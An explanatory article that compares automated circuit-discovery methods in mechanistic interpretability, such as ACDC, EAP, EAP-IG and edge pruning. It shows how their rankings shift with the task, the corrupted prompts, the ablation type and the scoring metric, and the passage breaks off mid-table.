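# How rankings of interpretability methods depend on the task and the corrupted prompts

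## What a ranking of circuit and feature methods compares

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability explain what a trained neural network does by breaking its internal computation into parts. Much of their work on language models involves finding the few parts of the network that produce one narrow behaviour, such as ending a sentence with the right name. About a dozen methods now automate this search. To compare them, researchers run several on the same behaviour, score what each one finds, and rank the methods by score.

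A ranking of circuit or feature methods holds for the behaviour, prompts, model and score used to produce it, but often not for another behaviour. Most of the methods, and several of the test behaviours, date from 2021 to 2024. The rankings from those years are out of date, but their vocabulary is still in use. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) kept nearly all of it in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), which puts circuit methods and feature methods on two public leaderboards.

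### A transformer as a graph

Today's language models are mostly transformers, networks that process text in layers. A layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one word position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and takes the total so far as its input. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write this as

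y(i) = f( y(0) + y(1) + … + y(i − 1) )

where y(0) is the numerical encoding of the prompt, y(i) is the output of component i, and f is whatever that component computes. The input is a plain sum, so a researcher can single out any one term in it and change that term alone. This is why the graph picture works. The heads and MLPs are the nodes, and an edge connects a node to each later node that has its output as part of the input.

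GPT-2 small, the usual subject of early circuit work, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in the model. The total is so high because each head has three inputs (query, key and value), and an edge into each one counts separately.

A circuit is a subgraph of this graph that supposedly carries out a task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) manually found a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, which became the standard test case for the automatic methods.

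### Patching one sentence

The behaviour studied is indirect object identification (IOI). In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary". They score the model by its logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw score a model gives a candidate word before converting scores to probabilities. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

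To see which parts matter, one needs a second prompt on which the behaviour disappears. Change the second "John" to "Sally", and nothing in the sentence favours Mary over John any longer. The original is the clean prompt and the altered version is the corrupted prompt, or counterfactual. Activation patching then goes like this:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the output of every component.
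2. Run it on the clean prompt, but at one chosen edge feed in the saved corrupted value.
3. Compare the logit difference with that of an untouched clean run.

If the difference drops, say from 3.5 to 2.0, the edge carried something the model uses to tell the two names apart, perhaps the fact that "John" occurs twice. If the difference doesn't change, the edge has no effect on this task, at least on its own.

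A test that switches off one part at a time will underrate parts that have backups. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the attention heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads began doing the same job.

The same operation can test a whole circuit. Researchers corrupt every edge outside the circuit, leave the edges inside it alone, and measure how much of the score remains.

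A corrupted value is only one possible substitute. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, classify the options, which researchers call ablation types. Zero ablation replaces a component's value with zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its value on another random prompt from the task. Counterfactual ablation takes the value from the paired corrupted prompt, as in the steps above. Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which uses a constant tuned by gradient descent to disturb the model's output as little as possible. They tune the constant because a substitute can disturb the output in two ways. It deletes information, which is the effect a researcher wants to measure, but it can also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing, for instance by pushing the model towards a name from another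 sentence.

### The tasks

A task is a set of prompts, usually paired with corrupted versions, and a score for the model's answer. Six tasks recur in the comparisons. Greater-than comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) give the docstring example in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, and the last three tasks come from MIB.

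| Task | Example of a clean prompt | Answer | One way to corrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Mary | The second "John" becomes "Sally" |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any of 33 to 99 | "1732" becomes "1701" |
| Docstring | A Python function with the arguments files, obj, state, size, shape and option, whose documentation has covered state and size and breaks off at the next ":param" | shape | Random words replace the argument names |
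| Two-digit arithmetic | "The sum of 27 and 64 is:" | 91 | "The sum of 42 and 29 is:" |
| Multiple-choice questions (MCQA) | "Salmon meat is pink. What color is salmon meat?", with pink as option D | D | Pink moves to option C |
| ARC science questions | "How does a tiger get stripes?", with the tiger's parents as option D | D | The options change order, and the right one is now B |

Tasks differ in their scores as well as their prompts. For greater-than, Hanna and colleagues add up the probabilities of all end years after the start year and subtract the probabilities of the rest. This score ranges from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averages 0.817. IOI and docstring use a logit difference. Every task in MIB also uses the logit difference between the clean prompt's answer and the corrupted prompt's.

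MCQA questions contain their own answers, so they isolate the step from knowing the answer to giving the right letter. ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, uses the same format but requires grade-school science, and it comes in an Easy and a Challenge set. GPT-2 small got only 6% of the MCQA questions and 3% of the ARC questions right in Mueller and colleagues' test. A circuit for a task the model cannot do explains nothing, so both tasks require larger models.

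### The methods

Exact patching repeats the procedure above for every edge. An edge's score is the change in the output when only that edge carries the corrupted value. Each edge needs its own run of the model, or forward pass, so scoring tens of thousands of edges takes a prohibitive amount of compute.

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), by Conmy and colleagues, removes edges greedily, starting from the full graph and working back from the output towards the input. At each edge, it measures how much further removing that edge would move the model's output distribution from the original, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the increase is below a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently. Later tests run on the graph without the removed edges, which lets ACDC detect some backup effects that single-edge patching misses.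 The order of removal therefore also matters, and Conmy and colleagues report one case in which it changed their results.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the exact measurement with an estimate. Their method is edge attribution patching, or EAP. Take an edge from node u to node v, let z(u) and z′(u) be the clean and corrupted outputs of u, and let L be a loss, which for IOI is minus the logit difference. The score is

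EAP(u → v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · ∂L/∂in(v)

where in(v) is the input of v and the gradient comes from the clean run. In words: how far corruption would move the signal, times how steeply the loss responds to it. If the signal were a single number falling from 2.0 to 0.5 and the slope were −0.4, the score would be (−1.5) × (−0.4) = 0.6, an estimated drop of 0.6 in the logit difference. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield the scores of all edges at once, and the k edges with the largest absolute scores form the circuit.

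A slope at a single point can mislead, though. If the loss is flat near the clean value and changes steeply further along, EAP gives the edge a score near zero even though corrupting it would change the answer. With KL divergence as the loss the method fails altogether: the divergence of an unaltered model from itself is zero, that is its minimum, and every gradient there is zero too. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced, averages the slope over Z points on the line between the two prompts:

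EAP-IG(u → v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · (1/Z) Σ ∂L(x′ + (k/Z)(x − x′))/∂in(v), for k = 1, …, Z

Here x and x′ are the numerical encodings of the clean and the corrupted prompt, and Z is usually 5. This is the inputs variant, which blends the two encodings and runs the network on the result. The activations variant instead blends the clean and corrupted values inside the network, one layer at a time, so the compute it needs grows with the number of layers as well as with Z.

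Node attribution patching (NAP) makes the same kind of estimate for a node's whole output, using the gradient at u instead of the gradient at v. Keeping a node means keeping all its outgoing edges, so node methods start at a disadvantage on any score that counts edges.

Learned masks treat the search as a training problem. The model's weights stay fixed, and each part gets a coefficient α between 0 and 1 that mixes clean and corrupted values:

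α · z(u) + (1 − α) · z′(u)

Training adjusts the coefficients to keep the output close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes as many coefficients as possible to zero. The idea comes from subnetwork probing, which Cao, Sanh and Rush proposed in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021). They set individual weights to zero and measured how well the remaining network did on a linguistic task. Conmy and colleagues adapted the method to circuits by masking heads and MLPs and by mixing in corrupted values. Bhaskar and colleagues' edge pruning gives every edge its own coefficient and rounds it to 0 or 1 at the end. Uniform gradient sampling (UGS), by Li and Janson, keeps a running estimate of the probability that each edge belongs to the circuit. At each training step, UGS draws α at random, often exactly 0 or 1 and sometimes in between, and uses the in-between draws to update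 the estimate.

Conmy and colleagues' comparison also includes head importance score for pruning (HISP), which ranks components by an importance score and keeps the top k. MIB also includes information flow routes (IFR), which uses no corrupted prompt and keeps an edge when one component's output closely resembles the next one's input. The families can also be combined. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) describes a method that uses EAP scores to discard weak edges, then runs edge pruning on the rest.

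Feature methods are instead meant to locate a concept within a single hidden vector. They use a featurizer, which maps that vector to new coordinates where the concept may be easier to isolate.

### The scores

The oldest way to grade a circuit method is to compare its output with a circuit that researchers already trust. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does this for edges. It is the probability that the method scores a random edge from the known circuit higher than a random edge outside it, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. ACDC only decides whether to keep each edge, without scoring it, so Conmy and colleagues run it at many thresholds and draw the curve from the results. The reference circuit may itself be wrong, because someone found it by hand. Mueller and colleagues avoid this problem by training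 a small transformer to implement a circuit they specify in advance, but the resulting model is artificial.

Faithfulness needs no reference circuit. Let m be the task score, N the full model, C the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and ∅ the model with everything ablated. MIB uses

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

so that 0 means the circuit does no better than nothing and 1 means it matches the full model. The circuit of Wang and colleagues can serve as a worked case. The full model's logit difference was 3.56 and the circuit fell short of it by 0.46, so m(C) = 3.10. They ablated with averages over prompts that contain three unrelated names, where neither candidate has an advantage, so 0 is a reasonable guess for m(∅). That gives f = 3.10/3.56 = 0.87. Now suppose the corrupted prompts had favoured "John" as strongly as the clean ones favour "Mary", so that m(∅) = −3.56. If the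 circuit still scored 3.10, f would be 6.66/7.12 = 0.94.

The value of f also depends on how large a circuit the researcher allows, so Mueller and colleagues compute f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plot f against size. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under that curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best. The two can disagree because f can exceed 1. Some heads in GPT-2 small reduce the model's preference for the right name, so a circuit that leaves them out may outperform the full model. Values of f above 1 improve the circuit's CPR but worsen its CMD.

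Random circuits in MIB score close to 0.25 on CPR and 0.75 on CMD. Both scores follow if a circuit recovers nothing until it has half the edges, and recovery then rises in a straight line until it is complete with all of them. The area under that line is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which leaves 0.75 above it. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov were looking for circuits with 1 to 2% of the edges, small enough for a person to study. Circuits with up to 1% of the edges cover only one hundredth of the axis, so two methods could differ a great deal at these small sizes and still get nearly the same CPR.

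### The choices behind a ranking

Put together, a claim that one method beats another rests on six choices.

- The task. It fixes the prompts and what counts as a right answer.
- The corruption distribution, the rule for making corrupted prompts. The names of these rules are not reliable. "ABC" prompts in Wang and colleagues' work replace all the names in the sentence with three unrelated ones, while MIB's "ABC" prompts keep the first two names and change only the third.
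- The ablation type. Li and Janson ranked the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small by importance for IOI, and the order under zero ablation had a correlation of only 0.59 with the order under counterfactual ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, count the substituted value as just one of six settings in an ablation. The others include whether it acts on nodes or edges, at which word positions, and whether it damages a clean run or repairs a corrupted one. They tabulated seven earlier studies and found no two with the same combination.
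- The scoring metric: AUROC, CPR, CMD, or a plain KL divergence at one circuit size.
- The model.
- The seed, meaning one random draw. With the model and settings fixed, EAP returns the same scores for the same prompts, so there the only seed that matters is the draw of prompts. Edge pruning and UGS also draw random mask values during training, and a second run on identical prompts can end in a different circuit.

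The comparisons that follow keep to three of these: the task, the corruption distribution and the seed.

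## IOI, greater-than, docstring and compiled models: the first comparisons, 2023

The first ranking of automatic circuit methods came in 2023, when Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC and compared it with subnetwork probing (SP) and HISP on five tasks for which a circuit was already available. The scores are out of date, since EAP-IG and edge pruning came later, but the order of the methods already changed from task to task, for reasons that still apply.

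### Five tasks with an answer key

People had found three of the circuits by hand. The IOI and greater-than circuits are in GPT-2 small. The docstring circuit, found by Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak, is in a much smaller model with four attention layers and no MLPs. The other two circuits come from tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so we know exactly which parts perform the computation. The tracr-xproportion model outputs the share of letters so far that are "x", so for a, x, b, x it returns 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5. The tracr-reverse model reverses a sequence, turning 0, 3, 2, 1 into 1, 2, 3, 0.

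The circuits differ greatly in size. Conmy and colleagues count 1,041 edges in the IOI circuit and 262 in the greater-than circuit, out of 32,923 in GPT-2 small. The docstring circuit has 37 of the 1,377 edges in its model, and the compiled circuits have 10 and 15 edges. The samples were small, with 50 IOI prompts, all from one sentence template, and 100 greater-than prompts.

Conmy and colleagues drew the curve behind each AUROC by varying ACDC's threshold, the strength of SP's penalty and the number of components that HISP keeps. Each resulting circuit gives one point on the curve, which plots the share of the known edges that the circuit contains against the share of the other edges that it wrongly keeps.

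The ROC curves in this comparison join measured points with steps where many people would use slanted lines, and this lowers the AUROC. Suppose a method produces only one circuit, containing half of the right edges and half of the wrong ones, which is no better than chance. Slanted lines give it the correct score of 0.5, but steps give it 0.25. So an AUROC below 0.5 in this comparison doesn't necessarily mean that a method did worse than guessing.

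These are the edge scores when removed edges carry values from corrupted prompts:

| What the method optimises | Task | ACDC | SP | HISP | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Docstring | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 | ACDC |
| KL divergence | Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 | ACDC |
| KL divergence | IOI | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 | ACDC |
| Task's own score | Docstring | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 | ACDC |
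| Task's own score | Greater-than | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 | SP |
| Task's own score | IOI | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 | HISP |
| Task's own score | tracr-xproportion | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 | ACDC and HISP |
| Task's own score | tracr-reverse | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 | HISP |

The compiled models output numbers, not probabilities, so they have no KL rows.

ACDC ranks first, SP second and HISP third on all three language tasks when the methods are scored by KL divergence. With each task's own score, a different method wins each task, and ACDC comes last on both GPT-2 small tasks.

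ACDC's first choices on greater-than were fine, and its low score of 0.461 probably means that it was slow to reach the rest of the circuit. In their abstract, Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC picked 68 edges for this task, all of which earlier work had found by hand. That run, which also used the task's own score, found 26% of the 262 known edges without error. A method that found only those 68 edges would get an AUROC of just 0.26 on a stepped curve. A researcher who wants a short list of trustworthy edges and one who wants the whole circuit could reasonably rank the methods differently on the same runs.

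Scoring by edges favours ACDC over SP and HISP, which choose whole nodes. For fairness, Conmy and colleagues also scored every method by nodes, and they describe the results as broadly similar. That holds with KL divergence, where ACDC still leads on all three language tasks. With the task's own score, however, SP now leads on all three, with 0.941 against ACDC's 0.938 on docstring, 0.811 against 0.766 on greater-than and 0.797 against 0.777 on IOI, so the rank reversals between language tasks disappear. The docstring gap is too small to mean much, since every entry is a single number without an error bar.

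In an appendix, they write that "general conclusions about the best methods to use cannot be made", partly because results vary so much across tasks. Their table is better evidence for this conclusion than for any ranking of the methods.

### Tracr-reverse and the averages

The final text of Conmy and colleagues' paper lists tracr-reverse among the tasks on which ACDC has a higher AUROC than both other methods. In the table, ACDC scores 0.200 on this task, slightly above SP and far below HISP. The main figure uses the same corrupted values as the table, and the paper describes ACDC's performance there as poor on both compiled tasks. The claim holds only in the appendix, where removed values are replaced with zeros and ACDC recovers both compiled circuits perfectly. As the paper points out, almost all the weights and activations in a tracr model are already zero, so the result is weak evidence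 about ordinary language models.

The averages are also unsettled. One version of the text gives means over the five tasks of 0.692 for SP, 0.596 for ACDC and 0.407 for HISP. Atkinson and Prakash (2024), in a set of seminar notes titled *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, quote the first two and judge ACDC's results "relatively poor", listing docstring among its failures. But the table gives ACDC 0.982 on docstring. Averaging the three KL rows and the two tracr rows gives 0.717 for ACDC, 0.709 for HISP and 0.657 for SP, which moves SP from first to last.

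### Edge attribution patching against ACDC

Later in 2023, Syed and colleagues tested EAP on IOI, greater-than and docstring. EAP can't use KL divergence, for the reason given earlier, so they ran it with the task's own score and ran ACDC with both that score and KL divergence. EAP had the highest AUROC on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third. The paper's title claims a win for attribution patching without mentioning this exception.

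They defend it on two grounds: EAP has the higher AUROC when averaged over the tasks, and it costs far less to run.

Attribution patching is much faster than ACDC, which has to test nearly 33,000 edges one at a time in GPT-2 small. (Syed and colleagues overstate ACDC's running time when they call it exponential in the number of nodes. ACDC tests each edge once, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes.) Speed may settle the choice on a large model, where ACDC is too slow to use at all, but it doesn't make a method better at finding circuits. Attribution patching was about as accurate as ACDC on three tasks, so the paper's title, "Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery", overstates the result.

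The average is a weaker defence, because it depends on which tasks are included. In Conmy and colleagues' table, when every method uses the task's own score, SP has the best mean over the three language tasks (0.820, compared with 0.788 for HISP and 0.674 for ACDC). When the two compiled models are included, HISP has the best mean, at 0.724, and SP drops to 0.636. Nobody had a principled reason for weighting docstring completion as heavily as IOI, or for including list reversal.

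Syed and colleagues conclude that EAP outperforms all previous methods. They didn't plot SP or HISP, relying instead on the earlier finding that ACDC beats both. That finding holds on all three tasks only with KL divergence. With the task's own score, which EAP uses, ACDC had lost to both SP and HISP on IOI and greater-than. Because the order depends on the setting, beating ACDC doesn't imply beating SP and HISP.

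EAP also estimates patching effects poorly. On docstring, Syed and colleagues compared each edge's EAP score with its exact patching effect and found an R² of 0.27. The fitted line had a slope of 0.531, which they interpreted as EAP roughly doubling the true effects. Edges that start at the model's encoding of the input are among the worst outliers. As the value on such an edge moves from clean to corrupted, the logit difference changes quickly at first and then levels off. EAP uses only the slope at the clean end, so it overestimates the effect.

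Yet on two tasks this rough estimate matched the known circuits better than ACDC, which measures real effects. Syed and colleagues call that surprising. AUROC depends only on the order of the edges, so it wouldn't change if every score doubled, but a scatter this wide will usually change the order. The result may instead reflect human-found circuits that don't follow causal effects very closely. The two methods also seem useful together. When Syed and colleagues ran ACDC on the subgraph that EAP had kept, recovery on docstring improved, and they recommend this combination.

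Plain EAP has done worse in later tests. In *InterpBench* (2024), which uses small transformers trained to contain a known circuit, a randomly chosen ACDC score beats a randomly chosen EAP score about 91% of the time. *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the three language tasks and reports 0.71 for EAP on IOI. EAP beat ACDC only on greater-than, and only with the task's own score. The paper's IOI scores for ACDC, 0.98 and 0.97, are far above the 2023 scores of 0.869 and 0.589. They also equal the old docstring scores to two decimal places, so a column may be mislabelled, and it would be unwise to rely on this table alone.

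### Why the order changes with the task

The most obvious difference is size, as the docstring model has about one twenty-fourth as many edges as GPT-2 small. ACDC leads on docstring edges whichever quantity it optimises. Because it never restores an edge it has removed, a longer search gives it more chances to make a mistake that affects later decisions. The two GPT-2 small circuits also use different components. The greater-than circuit does its comparison in late MLPs, while the IOI circuit mostly uses attention heads. The docstring model has no MLPs.

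Some heads in the IOI circuit, the negative name movers, make the correct name less likely. When ACDC uses the logit difference, it keeps an edge only if removing it makes the score worse. Removing a negative name mover improves the score, so ACDC discards it, and Conmy and colleagues found no threshold that recovered these heads. The human-found circuit includes them, so each of their edges counts as a miss. HISP, like EAP, ranks by the absolute size of the estimated effect, so a head that lowers the score ranks as high as one that raises it by the same amount. With KL divergence, ACDC can detect these heads because removing them changes the output, but it recovered them only at very low thresholds.

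This probably explains part of HISP's lead on IOI, but it can't be the full explanation. Conmy and colleagues also mention negative components in docstring, where ACDC does very well, and mention none in greater-than, where it does worst.

Backups cause a different problem. Conmy and colleagues built a toy model in which either of two heads is enough to produce the answer. Its output is

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

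where x and y are the outputs of the two heads and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With x = y = 1 the output is 1. Set x to 0 and it is still 1, so ACDC removes that head for good. Now y is doing the work alone, and setting it to 0 changes the output to 0, so ACDC keeps it and reports half of the mechanism. HISP finds neither head. At x = y = 1 the ReLU is on its flat part, and both gradients are zero. SP finds one of the two, along with several parts that don't belong. IOI has backup heads of roughly this kind, so a method's score there partly reflects how it copes with redundancy.

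Gradient methods also seem to do better on the last step of a computation than on earlier ones. Syed and colleagues grouped their IOI scores by the function of the head each edge comes from. Edges from the heads that write a name to the output had scores well away from zero, while scores for edges from heads that do earlier work, such as noticing that a name has occurred twice, were centred on zero. Large scores were still reliable, since only six edges outside the known circuit had one beyond ±0.25. EAP would therefore look better on a task whose circuit consists mostly of final-step edges than on one with a long chain of earlier steps.

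### Human-found circuits as an answer key

All of these scores assume that the known circuit is correct, which is true for the compiled models. For the language tasks, Conmy and colleagues warn that the known circuits probably include edges that don't matter and miss some that do.

They also had to fill in many edges themselves. The original IOI work described groups of heads and how the groups connect, so they joined every head in one group to every head in the next, which brought the total to 1,041 edges. For greater-than, the published description would have connected every earlier layer to the queries of certain middle-layer heads, and those edges alone would have made up more than half of the circuit. As a compromise, they kept only the connections from early MLPs. A different choice would have changed every method's AUROC.

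One can test an answer key by running it as a circuit. On IOI, the key reaches a logit difference of 3.24, against 4.11 for the full model on the same prompts. On greater-than it reaches a probability difference of 72%, against 84%. Docstring is much worse:

| Docstring circuit | Edges | Mean logit difference | KL divergence from full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Answer key | 37 | −1.6 | 1.1 |
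| Original eight heads with all their connections | 464 | −0.62 | 0.83 |
| ACDC, KL divergence, τ = 0.095 | 34 | −1.7 | 1.2 |
| ACDC, logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| ACDC, KL divergence, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

The 37-edge circuit that served as the right answer doesn't do the task. Its negative logit difference means that, on average, it gives a wrong argument name a higher logit than the correct one. ACDC's 0.982, the highest score in the whole comparison, measures agreement with this circuit. Heimersheim and Janiak had suggested its edges as the most important ones, but they had no software for testing single edges. ACDC's 34-edge circuit closely resembles the 37-edge one and fails in the same way. The 258-edge circuit does the task slightly better than the full model, but at least 221 of its edges count as errors because they aren't among the 37.

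IOI has a milder version of the problem. At a high threshold, ACDC returned nine heads, all among the 26 in the human-found circuit. At a very low threshold, it kept 443 edges, some from heads that don't appear in the IOI work. Those edges count as errors under AUROC, but they could equally be real parts of the circuit that people overlooked, and the score gives no way to distinguish the two.

Conmy and colleagues also ran one comparison that didn't require a known correct circuit. The task was induction, which means repeating a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, as when "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" continues with "ley". They compared how well circuits with the same number of edges predicted the next word, and ACDC had a slight advantage above 20 edges. They then scrambled the model's weights to leave no mechanism to find. SP and HISP could still produce "circuits" that improved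 the score when removed parts were set to zero, and SP could also do so to some extent when they were replaced with corrupted values. ACDC was less prone to this. This is useful evidence for ACDC, though it comes from one task in a two-layer model.

Two papers from 2024 confirmed the doubts about the keys. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports statistical tests comparing each of six known circuits with randomly drawn circuits or edges. The two compiled circuits had the properties an ideal circuit should have, but the four found by humans had them only to varying degrees. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* reports a search for the inputs on which a circuit does worst. It found that the IOI and docstring circuits can give very different outputs from the full model, even on ordinary prompts from the task. The IOI circuit tended to fail on sentences about romance.

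Hanna and colleagues argued in the same year for judging circuits by faithfulness rather than overlap, and later task suites mostly did so. But the known IOI circuit is still used as an answer key. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, checks six methods against the IOI heads on GPT-2 small, using one seed to sample prompts. This is a sensible way to catch implementation bugs. *S^3martCirc* (2026) reports that its new method recovers a larger percentage of the IOI nodes than its rivals, and treats this as a reason to trust its circuits on tasks without a known answer. That percentage doesn't account for extra nodes a method keeps, and it comes from a single task.

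## Wider task suites on small models: from six tasks to twelve

In 2024, Hanna and colleagues compared EAP-IG with EAP by faithfulness, on six tasks rather than three. Overlap with a human-found circuit didn't guarantee faithfulness. The smallest EAP circuit with at least 90% of the nodes in the human-found IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0, and the equivalent circuit for greater-than reached only 0.51.

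EAP-IG matched or beat plain EAP on all six of the 2024 tasks, but most other rankings changed with the task or the model. Work from 2026 covers more tasks and newer models.

### Six tasks in GPT-2 small

Four of the six tasks were new to these comparisons. In gender bias, the model continues "The nurse said that", and the score is the logit of the stereotyped pronoun minus that of the other pronoun. Capital–country prompts look like "Tirana, the capital of". In subject-verb agreement (SVA), "The keys on the cabinet" needs a plural verb. In hypernymy, "diamonds, and other" needs a category such as "gems".

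Hanna and colleagues also included exact patching. They built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges from each method's scores, and went up to 2,000 edges if none of those circuits was faithful.

| Task | Prompts | EAP-IG against EAP | EAP-IG against exact patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1,000 | Close, both level off near 0.6 | Patching ahead, above 0.8 |
| Gender bias | 986 | Close, both pass 0.8 | Patching ahead up to 500 edges |
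| Greater-than | 1,000 | EAP-IG ahead by about 0.1 in small circuits | No clear winner |
| Capital–country | 190 | EAP-IG ahead by 0.2 or more at every size | No clear winner |
| SVA | 2,000 | EAP-IG far ahead | Both do well |
| Hypernymy | 198 | EAP-IG far ahead, and the gap grows with size | EAP-IG with KL divergence ahead at 2,000 edges |

EAP-IG clearly beats EAP on four tasks and nearly ties with it on two. Exact patching beats EAP-IG on IOI and gender bias but loses on hypernymy, and it leads on IOI only when it uses the logit difference rather than KL divergence. An estimate can beat the exact measurement because patching tests each edge alone, and the edges with the largest separate effects don't necessarily make the best circuit together. Hanna and colleagues warn that the winning hypernymy circuit may score well partly because it leaves out heads that work against the right answer.

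Hypernymy is also the easiest task to misjudge. GPT-2 small scores only 0.21 on the clean prompts and −0.07 on the corrupted ones, so a change of 0.028 in the raw score changes faithfulness by 0.1. With 198 prompts, small gaps between methods on this task are weak evidence that one method is better.

Two further comparisons in the same paper show how much the results depend on the choice of tasks. The first compares EAP-IG with a simpler version that averages the gradient at the clean and corrupted prompts, with no points in between. EAP-IG beats it only on SVA, so a suite without SVA would have shown no benefit from the extra points. The second compares EAP-IG with a variant from Miller and colleagues' software. EAP-IG beats the variant on every task except IOI, so anyone testing on IOI alone would have missed the difference.

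Hanna and colleagues used one set of prompts per task. They reported the ranking for each task, without averaging across tasks or testing the ranking statistically. They did repeat the comparison in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, with 100 prompts per task, and EAP-IG again did better than EAP wherever they could see a difference.

### The missing edge in subject-verb agreement

On SVA, EAP's circuits fail completely until they have 1,000 edges, partly because EAP picks many heads without picking any edge that leads into them. Such a head receives only corrupted input, which is the same as leaving it out, so Hanna and colleagues remove it. At 100 and 200 edges, this removes the entire circuit. At 1,000 edges, it leaves 807 of EAP's edges, compared with 916 for EAP-IG.

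The more important cause is probably that EAP's circuit lacks one edge, from the input embeddings to the first MLP. Every other method in the comparison gives this edge a high score. Without it, the first MLP receives the encoding of "key" where the prompt has "keys", and passes the wrong grammatical number on to every component that reads its output. Hanna and colleagues call this the likely explanation. Adding the edge to EAP's circuit would test it directly.

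SVA also shows that the choice of score can reverse the ranking of methods. At around 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlaps more with the exact-patching circuit than EAP-IG's does, but EAP-IG's circuit is faithful and EAP's is not. This can happen because a single missing edge can disable a circuit while barely changing its overlap score.

The collapse didn't recur in the two larger models, although Hanna and colleagues didn't test very small circuits in them. One of the largest gaps in the suite may therefore be specific to one task in one model.

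### Edge pruning and the size of the dataset

Bhaskar and colleagues tested edge pruning on four tasks in GPT-2 small, including greater-than and a version of IOI with several sentence templates. They describe the method as competitive with or better than earlier methods on simple tasks and much better on complex ones. On multi-template IOI, it matched the faithfulness of the next-best method with 2.65 times fewer edges. The 2023 comparison of ACDC, SP and HISP used a single IOI template, so the difficulty of an IOI test can depend on which version is used.

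The number of prompts matters too. According to Bhaskar and colleagues, ACDC can't handle more than a few hundred examples. Edge pruning ran on 100,000 IOI examples and beat earlier methods there on speed and performance. A learned mask is trained on the prompts, so it can benefit more from a large dataset than a method that only averages scores over them.

Very small circuits still perform much worse than the full model. One edge-pruning circuit for the greater-than task keeps 0.23% of the edges and has a probability difference of 0.44, compared with about 0.8 for the full model. Bhaskar and colleagues discuss ACDC, EAP and node pruning as earlier methods, but not EAP-IG, which came out in the same year as edge pruning. These results therefore don't show whether edge pruning or EAP-IG is better.

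### Twelve tasks in two models

Short task lists are still common. *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) tested a new method on only IOI, SVA and MCQA, though in four models. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

Their method, spectral circuit analysis (SCA), needs no corrupted prompts. It looks for whatever stays the same across different wordings of a prompt:

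1. Take 100 prompts for a task and write five paraphrases of each. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights for every paraphrase, and average over the five.
2. In each layer, treat the attention heads as one block and the MLP as another. For each block, use singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of vectors, and keep enough directions to cover 95% of the gradients' squared size.
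3. Give each head u in block B the score I(u) = c(B) · s(u). Here c(B) measures how closely the gradients from different prompts agree in direction, with 1 for perfect agreement, and s(u) is the head's share of the block's main directions, adjusted for its number of weights.

Zhang and colleagues compared SCA with EAP, EAP-IG, EAP-IG with KL divergence and three simple baselines. Each method ranks the model's 144 attention heads, and the score r(K) measures how much of the effect remains after patching the top K heads. The score starts at 1 and ends at 0, and it falls quickly when the ranking is good.

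It's unclear what r(K) measures. The formula describes restoring the top heads to their clean values in a corrupted run, which tests what those heads can do by themselves. The figure captions describe corrupting the top heads in a clean run, which tests how much the model depends on them. The two tests can give different results if the model has backup heads. Both tests require corrupted prompts, even though SCA doesn't.

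Zhang and colleagues publish curves rather than a table of scores, so the verdicts below are based on their descriptions of the curves. "EAP-IG" refers to both versions of that method.

| Task | Ahead in GPT-2 small | Ahead in Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Level | Level |
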